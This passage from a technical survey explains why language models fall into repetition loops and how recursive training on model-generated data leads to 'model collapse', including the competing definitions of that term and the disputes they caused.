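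That is good evidence that the likelihood objective doesn't prevent loops, but weaker evidence for Welleck and colleagues' claim that the objective gives the wrong probabilities. They point out that the model's top prediction had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. But a perfect model could show the same gap. If the next word is "the" 40% of the time and otherwise one of a thousand new names, the top prediction is always "the", even though the actual word is usually a name. Under pure sampling, GPT-2 also looped at close to the human rate, which suggests that likelihood training got the overall frequency of loops about right.

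Unlikelihood training did not remove the feedback either. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained this way, the probability of another copy still rose with each repetition. Their method, DITTO, trains models on artificially repeated sentences and, in their main text-continuation experiment, aims to give each copy half the probability of the one before. After this training, the probability fell with repetition.

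With greedy decoding, DITTO reduced the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9% and slightly improved perplexity. The full version of unlikelihood training reduced duplicates further, to 0.05%, but human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues found that the unlikelihood model's text often had little to do with the opening it was meant to continue.

### Repetition in the training data

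Li and colleagues propose a simpler cause, that models learn to repeat from repetitive text. They divided each of five text collections into six parts by how repetitive the passages were, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition under greedy decoding. Their output contained over ten times as much repetition as the training text.

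The researchers then tested the cause more directly with "repetition dropout". A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. During training, repetition dropout randomly hides repeated phrases from attention, so the model has to predict words without them. On Wikipedia text, this cut the share of duplicate word pairs from 47% to 10%. Hiding the same number of random tokens cut it only to 38%, so the repeated phrases mattered. Repetition dropout also worsened perplexity from 22 to 28.

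Li and colleagues also argue that rival remedies work because they penalise repetition in the training data, but their evidence for this is less convincing. One method they retested, from *Straight to the Gradient* (2021), changes training to favour words that haven't yet appeared in the text. The full method reduced duplicate pairs to 12%. A version that acted only on repeated words reached 18%, and one that acted on an equal number of randomly chosen earlier words reached 23%. The random version therefore achieved about 70% of the full reduction, which the data explanation does not easily explain.

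The training data also contain few loops to imitate. Xu and colleagues found that a sentence was immediately repeated in only 0.02% of cases in their Wikipedia corpus. Models probably learn something broader and more useful, which is to copy words such as names from earlier in the text. An article about a general will mention the general again, so copying the name improves a model's predictions. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier appearances of words tied to an article's subject, a trained model became noticeably worse at predicting those words. Hiding earlier uses of grammatical words made little difference.

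In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a great deal. The choice of fine-tuning data made a bigger difference for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text left 54% duplicate pairs, compared with 15% for Alpaca. The Alpaca dataset itself contained about half as much repetition as the Wikipedia-based one, but the two also differed in subject and format.

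### Circuits that copy earlier text

Some attention components, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reviews evidence that these heads appear abruptly early in training, and that disabling them removes most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. A developer therefore can't just remove these heads to stop repetition loops.

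Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked at individual neurons instead. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small language models and picked out the neurons whose activity rose most when a loop began. Switching these neurons off in new texts removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on in ordinary texts caused loops. Switching on random neurons also did so, but less often. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that the neurons they identified account for roughly 30% of the problem, and they do not explain the other 70%.

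A second mechanism may explain part of the remainder. Mahaut and Franzon had the base model Pythia greedily continue the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. The model repeated itself in 82% of cases. For each repeated passage, they also wrote a prompt that already contained the passage twice, so that the model produced the same loop by following an obvious pattern.

Some attention heads contributed to the loop in both conditions, others in only one. Nearly all heads pushed slightly towards repetition after the natural prompts, but after the prompts with two copies, most had little effect and a few pushed against it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes natural repetition as a fallback that emerges very early in training, in which attention settles on tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

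Mahaut and Franzon also report that the model gave the loop a high probability from the start after natural prompts, but a low one at first after the other prompts. This difference is partly built into the design, because they chose the most likely continuations of the natural prompts as the repeated passages.

The explanations conflict less than the papers suggest. Training text makes copying useful, and attention heads and neurons carry it out. That training text contains few long loops, so likelihood training teaches the model little about them. Greedy decoding then always picks the copied token, even if it is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Intervening at any of these points can reduce loops, so a successful remedy doesn't prove that the cause it targets is the only one.

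### Reasoning models that loop

Loops became less common as instruction tuning improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

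At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), every reasoning model looped at least sometimes. Among Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its outputs, the looping rate was 76% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) and 37% for the largest (32 billion). OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was distilled from QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B itself. The distilled model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings.

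Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have caused the looping, at least in the one model family that allowed a comparison. Phi-4-reasoning looped about as often as a version with some additional reinforcement learning.

Pipis and colleagues reason that a student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would not loop much more than the teacher. They therefore attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning, and show with small models how such errors can produce loops. In their task, the model has to get from a start node to a goal through a junction with five exits. In the training examples, the path takes the correct exit 70% of the time and returns to the start the other 30%.

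A model that can't identify the correct exit will divide the 70% among all five, at 14% each. Returning to the start is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then returns to the start every time, although the training examples usually moved forward. A trained model behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal only 5% of the time, less than the 20% expected from a random exit.

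Raising the temperature stopped the loops but did not help the model learn the right exit. When the training examples also included some wrong exits, the model at temperature 1 took an average of 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker students likewise wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even when they no longer looped.

Much smaller errors can also cause loops. In another version, the exits in the examples were chosen at random, so the model only had to learn a probability of 20% for each. It came close, but it tended to slightly favour the same exits from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding therefore kept going down the same dead ends and reached the goal 44% of the time. At the higher temperatures, the model succeeded about 99% of the time and took no more steps than a perfect learner.

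In a further experiment that bears on the older dispute about the training objective, the researchers replaced one training example in 1,000 with an endless loop between the start and the junction. The trained model's probability of going back then climbed towards 1 as a loop went on, while without these examples it stayed roughly constant. A perfect learner's probability would climb too. In an ordinary example, one round trip has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and five in a row have a probability of about 0.04%. Looping examples make up 0.1% of the training data, so after five round trips the text is more likely to be a looping example than an ordinary one. Some web pages also repeat themselves endlessly, so a language model may be right to predict that a long loop will continue, and the prediction is unhelpful only because the model itself wrote the loop.

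*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test called LoopBench, whose 700 problems include long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles with many steps. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The table shows how often some of the open models looped at temperature 0.6, even with a mild penalty on repeated tokens.

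| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 25% | 1% |

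Numerical loops were common in all types of model and persisted at temperature 1, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. Leading closed models from 2025 looped less often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 still looped on 5–7% of the problems, nearly always by repeating digits.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in both model families in the table, larger models had fewer statement loops, though in Qwen3 a rise in numerical loops cancelled this out. On distillation, Duan and colleagues found that one distilled model looped less than many others, which doesn't show whether distilled models loop more than their own teachers.

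They also looked inside two of the models and found that the entropy of the next-token probabilities dropped to nearly zero when a loop began. *LoopGuard* (2026) similarly describes a "low-entropy repetitive regime" that is hard to leave. The drop in entropy happens while the model writes one text and its weights stay fixed, whereas the "entropy collapse" that RLVR researchers monitor happens over the course of training. A developer therefore can't tell which of the two has occurred from a low entropy reading on a single response.

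Before a statement loop became word-for-word, the models often repeated the same ideas in different words and began many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity to catch this stage. It flagged 64–76% of statement loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens before the repetition started, but it also wrongly flagged 24–34% of normal responses.

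## Training successive models on their predecessors' output

A repetition loop doesn't change the model that wrote it, and the damage lasts only if someone trains another model on the text. Recursive training also passes on omissions that no reader could spot in a single text, because any finite collection of generated text leaves some things out.

### Resampling a distribution

The simplest version starts with a known distribution and uses no neural network. Each step draws n outcomes at random from the current distribution and uses their shares of the sample as the next distribution. This is recursive training with perfect models, each of which reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly.

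A rare outcome can be missing from a sample by chance. An outcome with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 draws about 37% of the time. If it is absent, its share of the next distribution is zero, so it can never come back.

Rare outcomes disappear by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that an outcome's expected share of the next sample equals its current share, p. If each sample replaces the last, the new share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the sample size. As shares rise and fall over successive samples, rare outcomes are lost first because they start closest to zero. Population geneticists call this process drift and have studied it since the 1920s, with gene variants in place of words.

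Given unlimited generations, the process must end with a single outcome. However varied the current distribution is, the next n draws could all give the same result, and for a fixed n the chance of this never falls below a certain positive value. A set of identical draws is therefore bound to occur eventually, and every later sample repeats that result. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this total collapse.

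An outcome can survive even if it wasn't the most common at the start. In the earlier pet example, dog starts with a share of 40%, and its expected share stays at 40% throughout. Since its final share must be either 100% or zero, dog survives in 40% of runs, while tortoise survives in 2%.

### How long the losses take

The time to reach a single outcome depends on the sample size and on how evenly the outcomes are split at the start. Baxter, Blythe and McKane, in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, give the expected time for gene variants, which also applies here. With two outcomes, it is about 2nH generations, where n is the sample size and H is the entropy of the starting split in natural-log units. If n is 1,000, an even split lasts about 1,390 generations and a split of 99.9% to 0.1% lasts about 16.

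With more outcomes, their general formula becomes

2n Σ (1 − pᵢ) ln[1/(1 − pᵢ)].

This still grows in proportion to sample size, but no longer in proportion to entropy. For ten equally likely outcomes, the formula gives about 1.9n generations, whereas 2nH would give 4.6n. It never exceeds 2n, however many outcomes there are.

Individual rare outcomes disappear much sooner. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original data. The table applies one of their formulas to a word that makes up a small part of a large sample.

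| Expected occurrences in the first sample | Lost by sample 1 | Lost by sample 10 | Lost by sample 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 14% |

*First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar formula on a small neural network. The network learned to predict sequences with 30 possible states, then was retrained repeatedly on 100,000 of its own predictions. Over 100 runs, it lost its first state after an average of 311 rounds, and the spread of times closely matched the prediction from resampling alone.

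These timescales are reassuring for common words. A corpus of a billion words could take up to two billion generations to be reduced to a single repeated word, and nobody will train that many models. If a series of real models deteriorates within ten generations, either it is losing rare content or something other than sampling is causing the deterioration.

### Errors that don't come from sampling

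Shumailov and colleagues list two further sources of error. One is a model family too limited to fit the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model learns from data that already form a single bell curve, which it can copy exactly. The other is imperfect training, such as a learning procedure that favours some solutions over others.

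A bell curve can also collapse from sampling error alone. If each generation estimates the mean and variance from n samples and then generates n new ones, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, even though each variance estimate is right on average. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a factor below 1 reduces the variance by more than an equally distant factor above 1 restores. For example, a factor of 0.5 followed by one of 1.5 leaves 75% of the variance. The mean also drifts, so the curve ends up narrow and centered in the wrong place.

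This may describe image generators better than the pet example does. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that the number of possible images is so vast that a model never strictly loses one, since it can still generate combinations of pixels it hasn't seen. Language models also give every token some probability, so a missing word could return by chance, but the model's latest training data would contain no examples of how people use the word.

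### The first experiments

In the church-tower experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. To make each new dataset, they prompted the current model with every 64-token block of the original text and had it write the next 64 tokens, using a beam search that kept five partial texts at each step. They then fine-tuned the next model on the generated blocks.

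In one version, no original text remained in the training data after the first generation. In the other, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Without original data, the later models lost some of this gain but still learned part of the task. The paper describes the degradation as minor when 10% of the original data was retained.

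The design makes it hard to say what caused the damage. Human text entered the loop at every generation as prompts, which should have kept the output closer to the original subjects. Beam search had the opposite effect, because it tends to remove rare continuations. In the paper's theory, finite sampling is the main cause, but the language-model experiment didn't isolate its effect.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image models and trained each generation from scratch. They compared three data loops:

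- In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trains only on generated images.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model trains on generated images and the same fixed set of real ones.
- In the fresh data loop, each model trains on generated images and a new set of real ones.

They also varied how they sampled the images. Many image generators have a setting that trades variety for quality, like temperature in a language model. With unbiased sampling in the fully synthetic loop, both quality and variety fell. StyleGAN2's faces developed cross-hatched marks that grew stronger with each generation, and a diffusion model's handwritten digits were illegible by generation ten.

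When the researchers favoured quality, the digits stayed legible, but variety fell faster. The diffusion model's output shrank to roughly one version of each digit. A researcher who saw only the digits couldn't distinguish this loss of variety from many-to-one collapse in a GAN, although the diffusion model had no discriminator.

A fixed set of real images slowed the decline in StyleGAN2, while enough fresh real images prevented it. Alemohammad and colleagues say that fixed data only delay an inevitable decline, but a handful of generations is weak evidence for that claim. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) reports a contrary finding by Bertrand and colleagues, that such loops need not collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough.

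### How much of the loss is sampling?

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the resampling prediction on lines of models. The first test used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, either all generated by its predecessor or drawn partly from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Le counted the rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) in the training text at the start and after 12 generations.

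| New human text at each generation | Rare words remaining | Resampling prediction | Rare words in the new text alone | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | – | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 49% | 49% | 15% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 60% | 1.3 times |

The prediction used only word frequencies and had no adjustable settings, so it is strong evidence that sampling explains the loss of rare words in this model. The table also shows why a little new text helps so much. At 10%, the new text alone contains only 15% as many rare words as the original corpus, but copying preserves many that arrived in earlier generations.

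Neural networks behaved differently. A small transformer that generated text letter by letter kept only 4% of the rare words after six generations of training on only synthetic text. It misspelled most rare words from the start because it had failed to learn them, not because of chance in sampling.

OPT-125m, by contrast, kept more rare words than resampling predicted. Le had it generate text by plain random sampling, without human prompts, and restarted from the pretrained weights at every generation. After ten generations, the text still contained 59% of the rare words, compared with a predicted 33%. Le suggests this is probably because the pretrained weights kept reintroducing words that had dropped out of the training text. If so, experiments that restart from a pretrained model may understate how many rare words models trained from scratch would lose.

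### Replace and accumulate

In the fully synthetic loop, each new dataset replaces the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that it's more realistic to assume data accumulate, because people don't delete old web data when a new model appears. They worked out how the two cases differ for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each fitted model generates labels, with fresh noise added, to train the next model.

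Estimating a single average shows how this works. Suppose the true value is μ, and the average of T noisy measurements is off by a random error e₁ with variance v. The first model's estimate is then

m₁ = μ + e₁.

The model generates T new measurements around the first estimate, m₁, and their average differs from m₁ by an error, e₂. If the new measurements replace the old data, the second estimate is m₁ + e₂. Each generation adds another independent error with expected square v, so after n generations the expected squared error is nv.

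If the new data join the old, the second estimate is the average of m₁ and m₁ + e₂, which is m₁ + e₂/2. The third is m₂ + e₃/3, because the new batch makes up only a third of the data. Halving an error divides its variance by four, so the expected squared error is

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the regression result, error similarly grows in proportion to the number of generations when data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error when data accumulate.

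Accumulation works only partly because later models get more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which each dataset is entirely synthetic but as large as the accumulated one would be. The error terms are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly. If the synthetic dataset instead doubled at every generation, the sum would never exceed 2. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that a suitable schedule of growing samples can keep successive models close to the truth indefinitely.

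The table gives the expected squared error in the averaging example as a multiple of the first model's error. In the last two columns, the dataset stays at its original size but includes some new real measurements at each generation.

| Generations | Replace | Synthetic only, growing dataset | Accumulate | Replace, with 1% new real data | Replace, with 10% new real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
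| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 43.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 50.3 | 5.3 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same pattern in language models. They trained small models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Replacing the stories made every type of model worse at predicting the original ones, while accumulating them left performance the same or slightly better. Larger, fully synthetic datasets slowed the decline but didn't stop it. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment measures drift away from those models' writing rather than from people's.)

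Image autoencoders were an exception. With accumulated data, their error on face photographs kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. A systematic error might explain this. If every synthetic batch in the averaging example is off by the same amount, b, in the same direction, the estimate moves by b/2, then b/3, then b/4 and so on, and these steps add up without limit. Accumulation averages out random errors well, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as blurring small details or sampling at a low temperature.

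### What a small amount of real or synthetic data does

Adding even a little new real data changes the long-run result. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves this for a general form of resampling. With no outside source, the distribution ends up concentrated on one outcome. If each sample has a fixed chance, however small, of coming from the original distribution, the models keep varying indefinitely, and their long-run average equals that distribution. Borkar calls this "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse.

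Being right on average is a weak guarantee for any one model. If each generation trains on 1,000 samples and 1% of them are new real data, it gets about ten real samples. An outcome with probability 0.001 will then appear in the new real data only about once in 100 generations. It will be missing from most generations and too common in some of the others. Similarly, the error in the table's 1% column levels off, but at 50 times its starting value. Borkar's proof also assumes that every model fits its data exactly, and it doesn't establish how fast the process approaches its limit.

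Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can harm performance. Le cites this work as showing that collapse can arise from small proportions of synthetic data.

The averaging example shows one way this could happen. Suppose 1% of the measurements come from a model whose estimate is wrong by half a standard deviation. The combined estimate will be wrong by 0.005 standard deviations, no matter how many measurements there are. With fewer than 40,000 measurements, ordinary random error is larger than this and the synthetic data hardly matter. With many more, the synthetic error dominates, and adding more data in the same proportions barely helps.

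This doesn't contradict the result on accumulation, because the two results rest on different comparisons. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays bounded over generations, and in their regression it does. But the bound is 64% above the error of a model trained on the original data alone. If every added batch had been real data, the error after ten generations would have fallen to about a tenth of its starting value. Whether a bounded but lasting loss counts as collapse depends on how collapse is defined.

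### Synthetic data in current pretraining

Developers already train on generated material, by accident and on purpose. Alemohammad and colleagues found images from several older generators in LAION-5B, a web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned its Think models on millions of reasoning traces from other models. But training sets have also grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third, which looks more like accumulating data than replacing it.

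Moderate amounts of synthetic data seem to do little harm to average performance. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on data that was up to half synthetic. With up to 20% synthetic data, performance stayed within 3% of the baseline on every type of task. Larger models tolerated about twice the share of synthetic data that smaller ones did for the same loss.

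Given that finding, current models are unlikely to fail suddenly from modest amounts of synthetic text. It's weaker evidence about the long run, because a share of synthetic text that is safe in one training run may not be safe over ten generations. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tests rephrased web pages, generated textbooks and mixtures with natural text on a large scale, but it too covers only one round of training.

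Average scores can also hide losses in the tail. In Le's experiment with OPT-125m, a line of models that received 50% new human text at each generation levelled off at a perplexity of 52, a modest rise from 47, but lost 11% of the rare words. With 30% new text, perplexity reached 56 and 19% of the rare words were lost.

How well filtering synthetic text protects a model depends on what the filter selects. In Le's fully synthetic trigram lines, keeping a random half of the generated text preserved 20% of the rare words, the same as no filter. Keeping the text most likely under a reference model preserved only 2%, and perplexity rose 11-fold instead of about 8-fold. Selecting for rare words preserved 56% of them but raised perplexity 12-fold, presumably because the filter also favoured strange sentences.

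These filters were based on how typical the text was, whereas a developer can often check whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. Riis proves, for a simplified type of language model, that selecting for quality or correctness can preserve structure that disappears when models republish their output without selection. This is a reason to expect better results from verified data, but as in RLVR, checking for correctness doesn't by itself reward variety.

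Even models that copy their predecessors perfectly make errors when the world changes. Le's model of this process shows how many, if new text supplies 20% of the facts at each generation, the models copy the rest faithfully, and 5% of facts change between generations. The models' accuracy then settles at 83%, and most of their errors are statements that used to be true. Accumulating old text protects rare words but also preserves outdated facts.

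## Eight definitions of model collapse and the disputes they caused

When generated data accumulate alongside real data in linear regression, a model's error rises by up to 64% and then levels off. Some researchers would call this model collapse, and others say it avoids collapse. In their 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such disagreements occur throughout the field. They reviewed 28 prominent papers by hand, noting which definition each one stated or assumed, and found eight different definitions. Many of the papers stated no definition, and some used several.

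The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper for 2026 with the same abstract but a more pointed title, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*.

### Three families of definitions

Three of the definitions use population risk, a model's expected loss on the real data distribution. Perplexity on real text is one measure of this risk. Four others concern the shape of the distribution the models learn. The remaining one concerns scaling laws, which describe how error falls as training data grow.

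| Family | Model collapse means that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population risk | Risk rises catastrophically | Perplexity jumps from 34 to 500 within a few generations |
| Population risk | Risk is at all higher than with real data alone | Perplexity is 35 instead of 34 |
| Population risk | Risk grows without limit | Perplexity rises by 5 at every generation and never levels off |
| Shape | Variance shrinks towards zero | A face generator ends up drawing nearly the same face every time |
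| Shape | Real modes disappear or blur together | Handwritten 4s and 9s merge into one shape |
| Shape | The real tail disappears | A model asked for pets never names a tortoise |
| Shape | Models produce data that the real distribution doesn't contain | A model writes about blue-tailed jackrabbits |
| Value of more data | The scaling law changes | Doubling the data used to cut error by 20% and now cuts it by 5% |

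Population risk is an average, so it can change little even when a model gets much worse on rare cases. Suppose 1% of real text concerns rare subjects, and a model's loss on that text is similar to its loss on everything else. If the loss on rare subjects then doubles and the rest stays the same, population risk rises by only about 1%, while tail risk, the expected loss on rare cases alone, doubles.

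The concept of model collapse overlapped with mode collapse from the start. In *The Curse of Recursion*, the first version of their study, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) explain that mode collapse in GANs inspired the name "model collapse", and that recursively trained models eventually reach a similar state. Their definition of late collapse included the entangling of different modes, but the 2024 *Nature* version dropped that phrase.

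The eight definitions probably don't cover every use of the term. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that researchers used it in various ways, and their own short list includes "collapse to uniformity", which has no clear counterpart among the eight. Their paper also uses collapse to mean notably worsening error in the experiments but error that grows to infinity, however slowly, in the theory. They write that accumulating data avoided collapse in every type of model they tested, but also that it only slowed collapse in the autoencoder trained on faces.

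### One graph and two verdicts

Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive generations of StyleGAN2 on a fixed set of real faces and a growing set of generated ones. Schaeffer and colleagues read the resulting graph as showing that the Fréchet inception distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that the real data only delayed an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the graph and concluded that it fits better with their own view, that accumulating data avoids collapse.

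Schaeffer and colleagues explain the dispute by definitions. One group counted any increase in population risk as collapse, and the other counted only an unlimited increase. (Schaeffer and a co-author, Koyejo, also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so they are describing a dispute in which they took part.)

This explanation is mostly right but oversimplified. Alemohammad and colleagues used their own term, Model Autophagy Disorder or MAD, which one of them, Richard Baraniuk, called "more apt" than model collapse in Rice Magazine's *AI's Mad Loops*. They explicitly defined a sequence of models as MAD if its expected distance from the real distribution grows with each generation. This differs from both definitions in Schaeffer and colleagues' account. A sequence with distances of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would meet the MAD definition even though the distance never reaches 2, but a sequence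 whose distance stopped growing would no longer meet it.

The two groups also disagreed about whether collapse is "inevitable", which is a factual question. Calling it inevitable is a prediction about later generations, and a plateau would contradict it. Agreeing on a definition couldn't settle this, but running the experiment for longer could help.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper from the MAD group, puts the disputed case in a separate category called "mitigated" MAD, in which the error of a line of models settles above that of the first generation. It lists accumulating synthetic data as one way to achieve this.

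### Eight verdicts on one regression

Schaeffer and colleagues state whether linear regression collapses under each definition. When generated labels accumulate alongside the real ones, they find collapse under two definitions, because risk is higher than with real data alone and the scaling law changes. When each batch of labels replaces the last, they also find collapse under two others, because the rise in risk is catastrophic and has no limit.

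They find no collapse under the four definitions about shape, whichever way the data are handled. This is partly because each generation in this example adds fresh noise of the same size to its labels, so the spread of the labels around the fitted line can't shrink. The regression therefore can't show whether accumulating data would protect the tails of a richer distribution, such as that of words in a language.

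Even the size of the increase depends on what counts as error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues subtract the noise in the test labels, which no model could predict, so their 64% limit applies only to the remaining error. The position paper's appendix mistakenly gives the same limit for error with the noise included. With ten input variables and 111 examples per generation, for example, the error including noise would rise by only about 6%. A reader could reasonably use either figure to judge whether the rise is catastrophic.

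### A language model that levelled off

In the church-tower experiment, perplexity rose over the first generations, then fell and levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues put the plateau at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. Shumailov and colleagues themselves describe the loss without original data as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If they mean that perplexity rose by that many points from the first model's 34, the increase is 59–82%, and they may have measured it at the peak rather than the plateau.

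Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result shows no unlimited rise in risk, no lost modes and no lost tails. In their view, it counts as collapse only because the later models wrote text that the original model would never have produced. They cite the paper as an example of stating one definition and then applying another.

They are right that a plateau isn't an unlimited rise, but their verdict on the tails is less convincing. When Shumailov and colleagues had the first model score the text of later generations, they found that more of it was highly predictable and a small part was extremely improbable. The improbable part is the invented text. But one would expect predictable text to build up if rare content were disappearing, and the *Nature* version gives this build-up as its reason for diagnosing collapse.

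The 2023 version also claims "only early signs" of collapse in fine-tuned language models, and defines early collapse as losing information about the tails of the distribution. Its claim is therefore closer to its definition than the position paper suggests.

Still, they didn't show directly that the tails had disappeared, because beam search alone could have made the later text more predictable. Le's experiment with the same small model showed that average perplexity can't establish this either. Counting rare words at each generation would have been a better test.

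### A bell curve that drifts on average

Shumailov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a bell curve that each generation refits to n samples from the previous one. To compare the result with the original, they use the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. For two bell curves in one dimension, this is

(μₜ − μ₀)² + (σₜ − σ₀)²,

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts mark generation t and the original. According to the theorem, the expected distance grows without limit, while σₜ shrinks to zero with probability 1.

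Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because of the mean, not because the tails vanish. Their reasoning is sound, but they wrongly say that the term that depends on the spread, (σₜ − σ₀)², goes to zero. As σₜ goes to zero, this term goes to σ₀². Its average over many runs approaches 2σ₀², because a few runs with a very large spread raise the average. Both limits are finite, so the shrinking spread can't account for an infinite distance.

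The mean, meanwhile, takes a random step with variance σₜ²/n at each generation. The variance estimates are right on average, so the expected value of σₜ² stays at σ₀². The expected squared drift of the mean after t generations is therefore tσ₀²/n, which grows without limit as t increases.

But the average is a poor guide to any single run. In most runs the variance falls, so the mean's steps shrink too. In a few, the variance first grows very large and the mean moves a long way, and these runs dominate the average.

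With probability 1, the mean settles at a finite distance from where it started. For large n, this distance, in units of σ₀, follows a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. About half of all runs end within 0.82 original standard deviations of the true mean, about 10% end more than 3 away, and about 1% end more than 10 away. Because this distribution has infinite variance, the expected squared distance has no finite limit, even though every run settles.

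Schaeffer and colleagues' statement that the means randomly walk away from the truth is thus correct for the average but not for a typical run. The *Nature* version's explanation of the theorem similarly says that the approximation diverges arbitrarily far from the original. The 2023 version was worded more carefully, describing the result as how far the models go "on average". In a single run, the loss of variance stops the drift. Alemohammad and colleagues noticed that sampling closer to the mean makes the variance shrink faster, which ends the random walk sooner.

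These changes are slow when each generation's sample is large. Suresh and colleagues found that the standard deviation takes roughly n generations to collapse, where n is the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, the mean would typically drift by about 0.3% of a standard deviation in ten generations.

### A definition for a single run

The closest thing to a published reply to the position paper is *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, which agrees that researchers have reached no consensus but objects to relying on population risk. Developers care about the one line of models they train, and can't afford to train many lines and average the results. The paper therefore defines collapse by what almost always happens:

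lim(n→∞) lim(T→∞) Pr(‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≥ δ) = 1, for some δ > 0.

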